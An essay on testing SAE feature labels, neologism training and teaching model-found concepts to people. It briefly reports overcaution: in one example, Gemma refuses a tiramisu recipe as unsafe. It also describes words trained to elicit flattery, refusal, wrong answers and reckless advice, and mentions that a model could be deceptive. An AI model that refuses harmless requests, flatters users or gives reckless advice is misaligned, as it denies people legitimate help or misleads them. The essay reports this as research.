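Once researchers have evidence that a model uses a feature, most start interpreting it by writing a label. A bad label can hide an unfamiliar dimension behind a familiar word, or fit so poorly that an ordinary feature looks alien.

### How a label is made

According to *DECODE*, an SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to inspect. Language models therefore write most of the labels. They describe passages that activate a feature, and researchers score each description by how well it predicts activations on other text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey these methods, which usually give the labeller only the passages with the highest activations. In one of their illustrations, the top passages mention childhood memories, an appreciation of science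 and a rewarding career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions". That label fits the passages, but "sentences from an application essay" would fit them too.

Human categories can affect every step of labeling, beginning with the choice of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. An intervention on one of its features might fail on text without that correlation. A label can fail for the same reason. If nearly every nurse in the text is a woman, a reader cannot tell from it whether a feature responds to nursing, women or both.

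Looking only at the passages that activate a feature most strongly narrows the evidence further. Suppose a feature tracks how often a passage repeats its own rare words. Contracts constantly repeat defined terms, so the 20 strongest activations might all come from contracts, and a labeller would probably label the feature "legal language". The labeller would never see that recipes and song lyrics also activate it moderately. Feldhus and Kopf also cite evidence that a component may represent different concepts at different activation strengths.

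The labeller then has to describe the passages in existing words, and if none fits, it will usually use the nearest familiar phrase. When the labeller is a language model, its descriptions are often too broad and can change with the prompt or the choice of model. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether these models also favour simple categories, such as names of cities, over relations, such as agreement between a subject and its verb, but they leave the question to future work. Such a bias would be serious in a search for unfamiliar concepts.

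Scoring catches some bad labels. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that GPT-4 predicted from the description. Only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, and even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). A high score may also reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description, and descriptions of random networks can score well too.

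People are also unreliable judges of labels, because they like explanations that sound human. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a study in which people rated three kinds of explanation for a program's moves in the video game Frogger. They preferred explanations modelled on the reasons human players gave, even though these had no direct causal link to the program's decisions, and their ratings fell as explanations described the real causes more accurately.

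### The odd-one-out comparison

Researchers can test whether a label fits by comparing a network's dimension with the human dimension of the same name. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. They gave people and a vision network the same task, which was to pick, from pictures of three objects, the one least like the others.

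The human data were 4.7 million existing judgements about 1,854 objects. The network was VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It can't point at a picture, so the team simulated its choices from the activations in the layer just before the output. They measured the similarity of two images, i and j, by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up the results:

similarity(i, j) = zᵢ · zⱼ

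The odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair. If a cat and a dog have a similarity score of 12, the cat and a cage 9, and the dog and the cage 7, the cage is the odd one out. The team simulated 20 million choices this way, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could predict each set of choices. Every object received a non-negative weight on every dimension, and the method pushed most weights to zero so that a few properties would describe each object. It started with 150 dimensions and discarded those that applied to hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for the network.

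Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions, using labels such as "round", "green" and "food-related". For each dimension, they saw 30 images in five rows. The top row had the highest-scoring images, and the rows below had progressively lower-scoring ones, down to the 32nd percentile from the top. The labellers saw no images from the remaining two thirds.

Two experts also rated all the dimensions without knowing which came from people. They classified most human dimensions as semantic, or about what kind of thing an object is. More of the network's dimensions were visual or a mix of visual and semantic. The experts found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall, but they rated only six of its 70 dimensions "unclear" in nature, compared with five of the 68 human ones.

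The team also checked the labels by mapping which parts of an image contributed to a dimension, generating new images that scored as high as possible on it, and changing the colour, shape or background of objects. The results mostly agreed with the labels people had written. But the generated images can only show what the top of the range looks like, which the labellers had already seen.

The direct comparison gave a different result. The team paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly across the objects. The correlation was 0.80 for the best-matched dimensions and lower for the rest. Across all pairs of objects, the similarities for people and for the network had a correlation of 0.55.

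The most informative images were those that scored very differently on a human dimension and the matching network dimension. Both people and the network had a dimension that looked like "animal". But some animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on the network's, while natural objects, cages and mesh scored high on the network's. The network's "string" dimension also included things that were not like string. Mahner and colleagues suggest that it might reflect thin, curvy shapes or some other property of the images.

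So the label "animal" described the top images well but not the dimension itself. People can see the things the dimension groups together, such as cages, but they don't group them the way the network does. We don't yet know whether a short rule would describe the network's grouping.

In many cases, people and the network picked the same object but relied on different dimensions. The team found these cases by removing dimensions one at a time to see which ones mattered for each choice. A test that only checks whether a model's answers agree with a human category would have missed this difference.

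VGG-16 dates from 2014, but four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did. One of them, CLIP, which learned to match images with written descriptions, had a smaller visual bias. The human dimensions come from judgements pooled over many people, so they may not describe how any one person groups the objects.

### Coffee and coffins

Labels for language models can fail in much the same way. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with more than 30,000 features. A language model, o4-mini, had written the labels. The researchers tried out features on short texts of their own and found several whose labels were wrong:

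| Label | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | The token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The token "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" on its own |

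They also tested the coffee feature by intervention. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model used words such as "casket" instead, so the effect matched the token rather than the label. If they had tried only sentences about coffee, suppressing the feature would probably have removed the word "coffee", and the wrong label would have passed the test.

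Features with similar labels could behave differently. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. Only two of the five sets of terms activated their own feature most strongly. Across the model, three features had the same label, "references to coffee", but activated on different words and had different effects on the output.

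The strangest labels belonged to features that were active on almost every token. One feature was labelled as representing discussions of climate change, but it activated on 96.67% of tokens. A labeller who sees only passages where a feature is active cannot tell that it is active nearly everywhere.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two more labels that were too broad. A feature labelled as third-person singular verbs actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Another, labelled as web development instructions, activated on code in the programming language Dart. When the researchers generated texts to fit the "web development" label, the feature did not activate, but it activated strongly on texts based on the Dart description.

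These labelling failures are not evidence of alien concepts. "Contains the letters *coff*" is an odd category, but it is easy to understand and apply. Many labels in the coffee study held up. One feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and other features responded to expressions of sadness and phrases such as "would have". The researchers chose their examples by hand and acknowledge that these are not representative, so the study does not show how common bad labels are.

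### Texts that should activate a feature but do not

A label based on activating passages can also be wrong about which texts don't activate the feature. If every top passage is a harmful request, a researcher may assume that the feature activates on all harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests this kind of assumption by measuring a feature's sensitivity, defined as the probability that the feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it.

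The researchers showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short extracts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. If the feature activates on seven of the ten, its sensitivity is 0.7. They did not use labels because, with a label, a failure could have come from either the label or the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt had also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

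The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Their labels predicted activations well on ordinary text, yet the features failed to activate on at least half of the new examples.

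The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the team had human raters check them blind. The raters judged 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" in kind from the original extracts. They gave the same rating to 83% of extracts that had activated the feature. They also rated 16 control texts, written for unrelated features, and judged all of them unrelated or only weakly related.

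Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. All these figures leave out rare features and those that need more than a few words of context. In the million-feature SAEs, these exclusions removed 79% of the features, which could easily include one for an unfamiliar concept.

When a feature separates texts that people consider alike, it may be responding to a property they have missed. A more ordinary explanation is feature absorption, in which one feature activates in place of another on some texts. For example, a "maths" feature may stay off for algebra because a separate "algebra" feature is on. To test for absorption, a researcher can check whether the same other feature activates whenever the first one stays off unexpectedly. If none does, she can train people with feedback to sort the texts. Tian and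 colleagues did not train their raters this way.

### Biases in sensory ecology

Biologists who study animal senses have had to learn not to treat their own perception as the standard. Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen (2019), in *Von Uexküll Revisited*, list three ways human perception leads to bad hypotheses about animals. For each, the table gives an example from Brebner and colleagues and a similar mistake about a model.

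| Bias | Example with animals | Similar mistake about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that animals perceive a signal as we perceive or measure it | A tiger looks orange to people, but its hoofed prey have no separate red channel and see it as the colour of grass | Assuming that a model receives "coffin" as a single word |
| Giving too much importance to what we find striking | People once thought that the red of the cape provoked fighting bulls, which do not see red | Labelling a feature after its most vivid passages |
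| Assuming that animals divide the world as scientists do | A jumping spider attacks a stick-figure mosquito in separate pieces as readily as a whole one, if the angles between the parts stay the same | Assuming that "animal" is a single category for a vision network |

Caves and colleagues think that researchers are now fairly good at remembering that animals can sense things people cannot, but worse at noticing when an animal misses a difference that is obvious to people. A human label can similarly hide a difference that a model misses. For example, the label "exposure to hazards" implies a distinction between danger and photography that the feature did not make.

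Brebner and colleagues recommend assuming that an animal has a sensory ability until there is evidence against it. Strong evidence that smell might matter to birds dates to 1911, but textbooks kept describing most birds as poor smellers for decades. An experimenter who believed the textbooks might hide food under one of two cups and take a bird's success as a sign of reasoning when the bird had only smelled the food. The recommended assumption is sensible for choosing controls but not for announcing discoveries, because a lack of evidence against an ability does not show that the animal has it.

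A test can also assume a human category. In the mirror test, researchers judge whether an animal recognises itself by how it responds to its reflection. Dogs rely heavily on smell, and some researchers have suggested that they might pass a version based on scent. Similarly, a researcher who tests only whether a feature follows meaning may miss that it follows spelling or position.

### False-colour images

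Biologists can show that an animal sees a pattern without saying what the pattern looks like to it. *Recording animal-view videos of the natural world using a novel camera system* (Vasas, Lowell and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with moving subjects. A mirror splits the light between two cameras, which together record ultraviolet, blue, green and red. Software uses these recordings to estimate how strongly each of the animal's receptor types would respond. In direct sunlight, the estimates agreed closely with those from a spectrophotometer (R² between 0.96 and 0.99).

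The last step is to display the receptor responses in colours that people can see. To human eyes, the petals of a black-eyed Susan are yellow all over, but their outer parts also reflect ultraviolet. Vasas and colleagues show a bee's ultraviolet, blue and green responses as blue, green and red. Brebner and colleagues show the same three responses as red, blue and green. The two choices would give the same flower different colours:

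| Part of the petal | Main bee receptors stimulated | Colour in the first scheme | Colour in the second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | Ultraviolet and green | Magenta | Yellow |
| Inner | Green | Red | Green |

The boundary, which is the finding, is in the same place in both pictures. The colours are only a way of displaying it. Brebner and colleagues warn that the colours in such images do not correspond directly to those an animal perceives.

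A false-colour image can also hide a difference. Birds have four cone types, but a picture for people has only three channels. In one image, Brebner and colleagues show the average of a bird's ultraviolet and blue responses. A patch with responses of 8 and 2 would then look the same as one with 5 and 5.

Researchers can make a similar picture of an unlabelled feature by giving it a number, shading each word of a passage by how strongly the feature activates there, and publishing many passages from the whole range of activations. Readers would see where the model registers a difference without first reading a guess about what it means. The display still leaves out whatever the feature combines with elsewhere in the model, just as the bird image leaves out a receptor.

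### Calling a feature alien too soon

A researcher determined to avoid projecting human categories can make the opposite mistake and conclude too quickly that no human concept fits a feature. A labeller giving up after a minute is only weak evidence for that conclusion. The Dart feature could have looked like a candidate for a dimension humans lack, because texts written to fit its first label did not activate it, but a more careful description explained the failure. Tian and colleagues also looked at features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most were fairly easy to interpret, and the automatic scoring was wrong.

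Buckner argues that people often judge other minds and machines against a flattering picture of themselves, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, some experimenters compared human subjects tested in a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, and ignored the difference. Interpretability researchers should therefore give people the same test before calling a result nonhuman.

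Researchers can adjust an image until it activates a chosen unit in a network as strongly as possible, and the results have included creatures like "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". Much of this strangeness may come from the method, or from looking at one unit at a time, rather than from alien concepts in the network. When researchers used a similar method on neurons in a live monkey's brain, they got similarly bizarre images.

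The odd-one-out experiment supplies a similar baseline. The experts could not tell what sort of property five of the 68 human dimensions represented, even though these dimensions came from people's own choices. The network had six "unclear" dimensions out of 70, which is no more than one would expect if the experts' failure to label a dimension had nothing to do with its being nonhuman.

People's explanations of their own choices are also an imperfect standard. Buckner describes experiments in which researchers asked people to choose between two options, secretly gave them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Most people readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A person who sorts passages correctly may likewise give the wrong rule, so researchers should test people's sorting as well as the rules they state.

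In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière identify two related errors. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking side factors that can make a model fail even though it has the ability being tested. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. Describing the network's "animal" dimension as a broken animal detector would be chauvinistic in this sense, because cages and mesh may belong to whatever the dimension detects.

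### A checklist for testing a label

1. **Write predictions first.** Turn the label into a rule, and record which new passages should activate the feature before looking at the results.
2. **Test the middle and low range.** Sample passages with strong, medium, weak and zero activation.
3. **Search for counterexamples.** Look for passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature, and for passages that activate it but do not fit.
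4. **Compare rival labels.** Include dull ones, such as a particular token, punctuation mark or position in the sentence.
5. **Allow the answer "no label".** Mix in sets of passages chosen at random, to find out how often the labeller invents a theme for them.
6. **Report the unexplained share.** Publish how much of the feature's activity the best label fails to predict.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature responds to the concept of coffee or to the letters "coff". She writes 100 passages of each of four kinds and counts how many of each kind activate the feature.

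| Passages | "Coffee" predicts | "Coff" predicts | Passages that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, by name | Active | Active | 97 |
| Espresso or latte, without the letters "coff" | Active | Inactive | 6 |
| Coffins | Inactive | Active | 91 |
| Tea | Inactive | Inactive | 3 |

If she had tested only the first and last kinds, both labels would have been right 97% of the time. Across all four kinds, "coffee" is right for 209 of the 400 passages (52%) and "coff" for 379 (95%). Only the passages about espresso and coffins distinguish the two labels, and she would not have thought to write them without a rival label in mind.

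The 5% error in this test doesn't measure the unexplained share, because she chose the passages to separate the two labels. To estimate it, she takes 500 ordinary passages that activate the feature, spread over its whole range of activation, and finds that 430 contain "coff". The label leaves the other 70, or 14%, unexplained.

Those 70 passages are worth examining because a network without random noise activates the feature for a reason in each one, though the reasons may differ. She can paraphrase the passages to see which still activate the feature, then look for a common property in one half of those and test it on the other half. If nobody finds a common property, but the activations stay consistent and removing them changes the output, she has a smaller candidate dimension to take back to the discrimination test.

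## Naming a new dimension and teaching it to people

Suppose a model relies on a feature, but readers cannot sort passages by it and no label predicts when it activates. Researchers can then refer to it only by its number in an SAE's dictionary. They could name it or try to teach it to people from examples. Experiments with new words have mostly used concepts that people already had, while the teaching experiments used patterns that experts had missed.

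### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue in a position paper that people will need new words to understand AI, because a word lets them refer to a concept before they understand it. A new word also discourages hasty conclusions. For example, in 2017 OpenAI described a single unit whose activation followed the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it a "sentiment neuron". A name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would have reminded readers that the property might not match the human idea.

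Words are also easier to combine than descriptions. Anyone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse", but a paragraph explaining a house would be awkward to reuse. A useful word needs the right level of detail. A name for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table is too specific because it would almost never apply, and "thing" is too general because it applies to nearly everything and conveys very little.

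One objection to coining words is that people can describe a new concept with existing ones, at whatever length it takes. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible but reply that such descriptions are too cumbersome to think with. That is a good reason to coin words, but it is a weaker claim than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

### Training a word

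The position paper included a small demonstration, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed into a fuller method. It has six steps:

1. Collect requests, each with one response that shows the concept and one that does not.
2. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, and copy its embedding from an unrelated word as a starting point.
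3. Add "Give me a ___ answer" to each request, with the new word in the blank.
4. Freeze the rest of the model, and adjust only the new embedding until the model favours the responses that show the concept.
5. Ask the model what the word means.
6. Put the model's answer into the prompt in place of the word, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the prompt lacks the word. Training a word therefore works best for something the model can already nearly do. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) cites work suggesting that such methods fail when a task is too different from the model's original training tasks. This limit suits the search for unfamiliar dimensions, which aims to name something already in the model.

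The fourth step minimises a loss. Write y⁺ for the response that shows the concept, y⁻ for the one that does not, and r(y) for how much training has raised the log-probability of response y. The loss, as Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, set it out, is:

loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β·r(y⁺))

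Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Park and colleagues set to 0.2, controls how sharply the loss responds. Before training, both values of r are zero and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 10 and lowers that of y⁻ by 5, the loss falls to 0.18. The second term is there because the model could otherwise reduce the loss just by making y⁻ less likely, without getting better at producing y⁺.

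### How well the words and descriptions worked

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Each word had 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions, and the team tested it on 100 new questions. They scored it by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the examples − usual score)

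If the model usually writes 800 words, the examples average 100, and the new word brings the model's average down to 170, the word has closed 630 ÷ 700, or 90%, of the gap. A result above 100% means the behaviour was stronger than in the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
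| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

The new words gave good control over everything except long answers. The method also worked on more complex concepts, such as answers full of references to islands. For four of five such concepts, the new word worked about as well as the examples used to train it.

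The 83% for long descriptions is impressive because nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. However, Gemma only answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into the final description, a single instruction. The prompts for these questions also contained the phrase that triggers the behaviour. If Gemma answered in very short sentences, Gemini could have inferred that the word meant "short" from the style of the answers, regardless of their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

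A description can also score well without describing the concept accurately. The description for wrong answers, which closed 127% of the gap, contained instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters and to make spelling mistakes. Such replies are wrong, but a person who read the description would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent, confident error as an example of the same concept.

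The single-word synonyms were much weaker. The average falls from 25% to 15% without the word for single-sentence answers, whose first synonym was "statement". Many of the synonyms also seem to reflect the embeddings the team started from in the second step. The team started the word for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the new word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. They started the word for frequent use of "like" from "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Researchers could train several new words for the same concept, each starting from an unrelated word, and trust only the descriptions that recur, to avoid mistaking the starting point for the meaning.

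### The case of "lack"

The most striking synonym, "lack", came from an early, informal experiment in which the team trained a word on single-sentence answers and then asked Gemma for synonyms. Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that they first took this for a failure. But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to a single sentence. Its recipe for tiramisu became little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat". The phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

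Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they seem unrelated to people but produce the same behaviour in models. Spelling does not seem to explain why "lack" is one, since they know of no synonym for brevity that shares a token with it. Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone, so in this respect "lack" was closer to the trained word than a plain English request was.

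The result shows that an ordinary word can affect models in a way the researchers did not expect, and that the effect can carry over to a larger model. It does not show that models have a concept people lack, because people already understand brevity, and the surprise is that this word evokes it. Calling the synonym machine-only also relies on the researchers' intuition. People asked to guess what a "lack answer" looks like might well say that it leaves things out.

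It is also unclear how much any odd word would have shortened the answers. Putting "accurate", the starting word for short answers, in the prompt closed 27% of that gap. A good control would be to try a few hundred random words in the same phrase and see where "lack" ranks. Google made both Gemma and Gemini, so testing another company's model would help show how widely the synonym works across models.

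### Words for concepts that a model defines

The researchers chose all the concepts in the table in advance, and all of them are human concepts. The two papers also describe words whose meaning depended on a model's own judgements, which is closer to what researchers need when searching for unfamiliar dimensions.

For the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them out of 5. They then trained a word to make Gemma favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in the word's sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8, and the answers tended to be effusive, with rich language. They also asked for answers that were "extremely not" good in this sense, although Gemma had never seen the word negated in training. Those averaged 3.2, and in the printed example Gemma refused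 to give a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that it might be unsafe. A person can learn something from this about what Gemma rates highly, although effusiveness is a concept people already have.

In the second paper the concept was "likely", defined as an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can understand this definition but probably could not apply it just by reading the two answers. The trained word produced likely answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Many of these answers were also short, so the team checked whether the word had come to mean "short". When they asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4% were short, so the trained word does not just mean "short". But only 24% of those answers were likely, which suggests that the word had produced likely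 answers largely by making them short.

A researcher could use the same approach to name a feature. She would have the model write many answers to each request, measure how strongly the feature activates on each, and use the answers with the highest and lowest activation as y⁺ and y⁻. The pairs would need the same controls as in a discrimination test, because the word will come to mean whatever distinguishes the two sets. If answers with high activation also tend to be longer, the word may just come to mean "long".

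Nobody has yet shown that training a model on a new word can help teach people a dimension they lack. The training could make the model produce more of the feature the word names, but the model's descriptions of that feature could still be useless to a human reader.

### What later experiments add

An experiment by Africa and Holmes (2026) shows how far a model's use of a word can differ from its description of that word. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, they trained words for harmful habits, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. They aimed to tie each habit to a word that users cannot type, so that the finished model would rarely show the habit. They then asked the models to define the word for reckless sports advice in one word, 90 times in all.

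| Model | Most frequent answers (out of 90) |
|---|---|
| Qwen | "imbalance" (24), "slight" (6), "risky" (4), "wrong" (4) |
| Gemma | "understand" (30), "lied" (19) |
| OLMo | "entity" (20), "object" (16), "thing" (8) |

Only Qwen's answers have much to do with recklessness. OLMo's resemble "thing", the word whose embedding the researchers started from. Yet all three models could use the word to recognise reckless advice, scoring at least 0.93 out of 1 when asked whether an answer showed the trait or which of two answers showed more of it. Humans already have the concept of reckless advice, so a model's failure to describe a word is not evidence that humans lack the concept. Longer definitions might have been better, but Hewitt also says that researchers do not yet know when self-description works.

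In a pilot study on smaller models, Africa and Holmes also tried training words only with requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", as in the original method. In 11 of 12 cases, the words failed a check on whether the model could recognise and compare examples of the concept. Words trained with direct questions, such as whether a passage contained the concept, passed on every model and concept, though one repeat run fell just short. This matters for naming a dimension of the input, because a useful name must help the model identify passages with the property as well as write new ones.

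The same paper supports using the random-word control for "lack". Before any harmful training, the sports word made OLMo somewhat more likely to give reckless answers, but so did every other single word the researchers tried in its place, including "thing".

For familiar concepts, a trained word may offer no advantage over plain English. Park and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. For short answers, the trained word closed 95.5% of the gap, and including the instructions used to write the training examples closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the word closed 69.2% and the instructions closed 85.7%. A researcher who trains a word for a supposedly unfamiliar dimension should therefore compare it with the best description anyone can write. If the description works as well and people can apply it, humans did not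 lack the dimension.

When Park and colleagues asked their model about the word for children's answers, it sometimes produced words that do not exist, such as "poornessily". They suggest these were probably failed attempts to output the new word, which had never appeared in the responses the model trained on.

Evidence is mixed on whether new words combine as ordinary words do. Berthon and colleagues trained words for skills such as rearranging a string of digits, and found that separately trained words could work together without further training. They included many other skills alongside the target skill in every training set. Park and colleagues did not do this, and when they used their two words together, the word for children's answers closed only 23.4% of its gap.

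### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

A word that works for the model may still mean nothing to people, so researchers must also test whether people can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues taught with examples instead of words. They turned concepts they had found in AlphaZero into chess puzzles for four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

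Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, the player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The paper reports the scores without linking them to named players.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
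|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players had 12 puzzles in each phase and the fourth had 16, so the fourth player's gain was one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

The puzzles in the last phase were different from those in the first, and may have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could notice that it gives material less weight than people do and often plays on both sides of the board, and so guess better on any AlphaZero puzzle. When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to student networks, they guarded against this by training other students on random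 positions, but the grandmaster study had no such control.

A control for general practice would have been easy to add. Because the players studied different concepts, the team could have tested each player on some concepts that only other players had studied. Suppose scores rose from 25% to 46% on the studied concepts and from 25% to 40% on the unstudied ones. Then 15 of the 21 points would have come from general practice, and only 6 from learning the particular concept.

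The players' comments help show what they learned. The player who studied the concept behind the bishop puzzle, in which AlphaZero provokes a pawn move before retreating, solved none of that concept's four puzzles at first and two of the four afterwards. Another player, who studied a concept about valuing space over material, found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan, and then chose the wrong move in a puzzle in the last phase. A correct first move therefore doesn't prove that a player understood the idea. The scores can also understate a player's understanding, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

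### Teaching eye doctors to see sex in a retina

Networks can predict a patient's sex from retinal photographs, which allows a simpler test because the right answer for each photograph does not depend on the network. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used explanations of a network's behaviour to look for differences between men's and women's retinas, then taught the features they found to 26 ophthalmologists.

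Before the training, the ophthalmologists' accuracy was not reliably different from guessing, or from that of 31 people without their expertise. Years of looking at retinas had apparently not taught them to tell men's from women's, presumably because they never needed to. After the training they did much better (p < 0.001). The effect size was 2.63, meaning the average gain was more than two and a half times the standard deviation of the scores. This is a very large effect, but it does not show how accurate they became. The gain would be about 10.5 percentage points if the standard deviation was 4 points, and about 21 if it was 8.

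This is better evidence of learning than the grandmasters' scores, because more people took part and they started near chance on a question with an objective answer. Practice alone is a less likely explanation, since the ophthalmologists already had plenty of experience with such photographs. A second group that practised with the same photographs but was not taught the features would still have been a useful control.

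The ophthalmologists could evidently see at least part of the information, so this dimension is not closed to human vision. But they may have learned only part of what the network uses. The statistical model in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* used features that specialists can measure, and it performed much worse than the best networks. To check, researchers could match photographs of men and women on all the features they had taught, then test whether the network can still tell the men's from the women's and whether trained ophthalmologists can.

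### A model that teaches

In both studies, researchers chose the lessons and gave everybody much the same kind of explanation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model could teach people through conversation. It would keep track of what the learner knows, offer examples and set quizzes to find misunderstandings. They call this agentic interpretability and contrast it with "inspective" methods, such as SAEs and probes, which examine the model's internals.

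The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. In a hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and selects puzzles to suit. Their paper reports no experiment.

The researchers test whether a learner has understood a concept by asking him or her to predict it on new inputs. The learner guesses the concept's value, ĉ, for an input x, and the researchers compare the guess with the true value, c = f(x). For a feature, they can find c by running the model on x and measuring the activation. Suppose a learner sees 100 new passages, and the feature activates on 50 of them. If she sorts 80 correctly after the lessons, compared with 52 before, she has learned something that predicts the feature, whether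 or not she can put it into words.

It's important that c comes from the activations and not from the teacher's own description, because a model that describes its own feature wrongly could teach that description very effectively. Kim and colleagues warn that models often can't reliably explain why they behave as they do, and the one-word definitions from Gemma and OLMo show how badly a model can define a word it uses well. The method also depends on the model cooperating, so Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods where a model might be deceptive.

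Conversations with people are slow, and they are hard to repeat because every learner asks different questions. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development. That could save time working out how to run a lesson, but it is a poor way to find out whether people can learn an unfamiliar concept. A simulated student might respond to the word "lack" just as the teacher does, and pass a test that every human would fail.

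### Interpreting success and failure

If people learn to predict a feature on new inputs, they have learned the dimension, though they may have lacked the concept before the lessons. Before concluding this, researchers should rule out shortcuts, such as sorting passages by length.

Failure is harder to interpret, because several things other than a human limit can cause it.

| Possible reason for failure | How to test it | Result that supports it |
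|---|---|---|
| The examples do not define the concept | Train a new classifier on the same examples | It also fails on new inputs |
| The lessons are bad | Use the same format to teach a difficult concept that other people have mastered | Learners fail at that too |
| The learners have the wrong background | Teach people with different expertise | Another group succeeds |
| People know the concept but do not act on it | Ask them to recognise it instead of choosing a move or an answer | They recognise it reliably |
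| The rule is too complicated to remember | Provide a written procedure and unlimited time | They succeed with the procedure but not without it |
| People cannot perceive the difference | Ask whether two inputs are the same, then display the cue with an instrument | They fail unaided but succeed with the instrument |

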